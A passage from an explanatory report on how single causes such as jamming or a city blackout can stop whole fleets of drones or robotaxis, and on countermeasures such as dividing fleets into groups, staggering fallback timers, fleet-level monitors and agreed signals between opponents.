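The taxi and boat failures are direct evidence that one cause can stop many systems. The claim that opposing weapons would drive each other into a war still rests on analogy, mainly with the trading case. No documented battle appears to have started with two automatic systems reacting to each other. But few such systems have faced each other, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that this won't happen.

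### Dividing a fleet into groups

Designers can reduce the risk of losing a whole fleet at once by giving parts of it different fallbacks and sensors. Suppose the 100 drones form four groups of 25, and each group has an independent 1 percent chance of dropping out. The average loss is still one drone per mission. If the mission needs at least 70 drones, it fails about once in 1,700 attempts instead of once in 100. But if it needs all 100, dividing the fleet raises the chance of failure from 1 percent to almost 4 percent, because losing any one group is enough to fail the mission.

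Those figures hold only if the groups fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's result makes that doubtful if only the software differs. Four different programs that all need GPS will stop together when an enemy jams it, so different sensors and links are probably worth more than different code. But engineers have to verify each design separately, which costs more and leaves less test evidence for each. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted by Marine Link, thinks that Starlink's low cost and wide availability outweigh the risk of an outage.

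Diversity inside a single vehicle has a different drawback, because disagreements between programs can cause stops. Swedish State Railways ran two different programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed. In Knight and Leveson's data, an average pair of programs failed together in only about 13 of a million cases, but exactly one of the two failed in about 1,380, and each of those disagreements would have caused a stop.

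### Staggering the triggers

Fleets can also avoid falling back at the same moment. Suppose each of 100 drones flies home after 30 seconds without a radio link. Jamming for 35 seconds sends them all home. If the waiting times are spread evenly between 30 and 130 seconds, the same jamming sends home only about five. An enemy who keeps jamming for more than 130 seconds still sends every drone home, and the drones with the longest waiting times fly 100 seconds longer without contact. At 20 meters per second, that is another 2 kilometers, which their safety proofs must cover.

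Staggering the return to normal is easier. During the blackout, Waymo sent its cars back to their depots in waves, which kept them from all joining traffic at once.

### Watching the whole fleet

A fleet-level monitor checks whether many vehicles are reporting the same problem. Waymo now has an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars request confirmation less often.

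This restores availability by relaxing a safety check, which would be risky in a war. If drones dropped a check whenever many of them reported the same trouble, an enemy could cause that trouble to remove the check. A safer design would let the fleet monitor add precautions or assign different fallbacks, but never overrule a vehicle's own monitor. The fleet monitor would still need a link to the vehicles, and in Wuhan a lost link may have been the original problem.

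Authorities can also limit the damage. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans that grow with the fleet and to test them in joint exercises with the city. China suspended all new permits for driverless vehicles a few weeks after the Wuhan failure (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The suspension kept fleets from growing but also delayed companies whose cars had not failed.

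### Signals between opponents

Opponents sometimes agree on signals because neither wants an accident. Under a 1972 agreement, US and Soviet warships maneuvering near each other had to use agreed flag, sound and light signals to show their intentions. Uncrewed systems could have a similar signal that means "this vehicle has lost its link and is going home".

Such a signal would help an opponent tell a fault from an order, but it would also reveal that jamming had worked, and an attacker could fake it to get closer. Both sides could limit the benefit of cheating by agreeing on an easily observed movement to go with the signal, such as a slow turn away from the border at a fixed height. If a drone announced a fault and kept approaching, the other side would then know the signal was false. But a slow, predictable turn would also make a drone with a real fault easier to shoot down.
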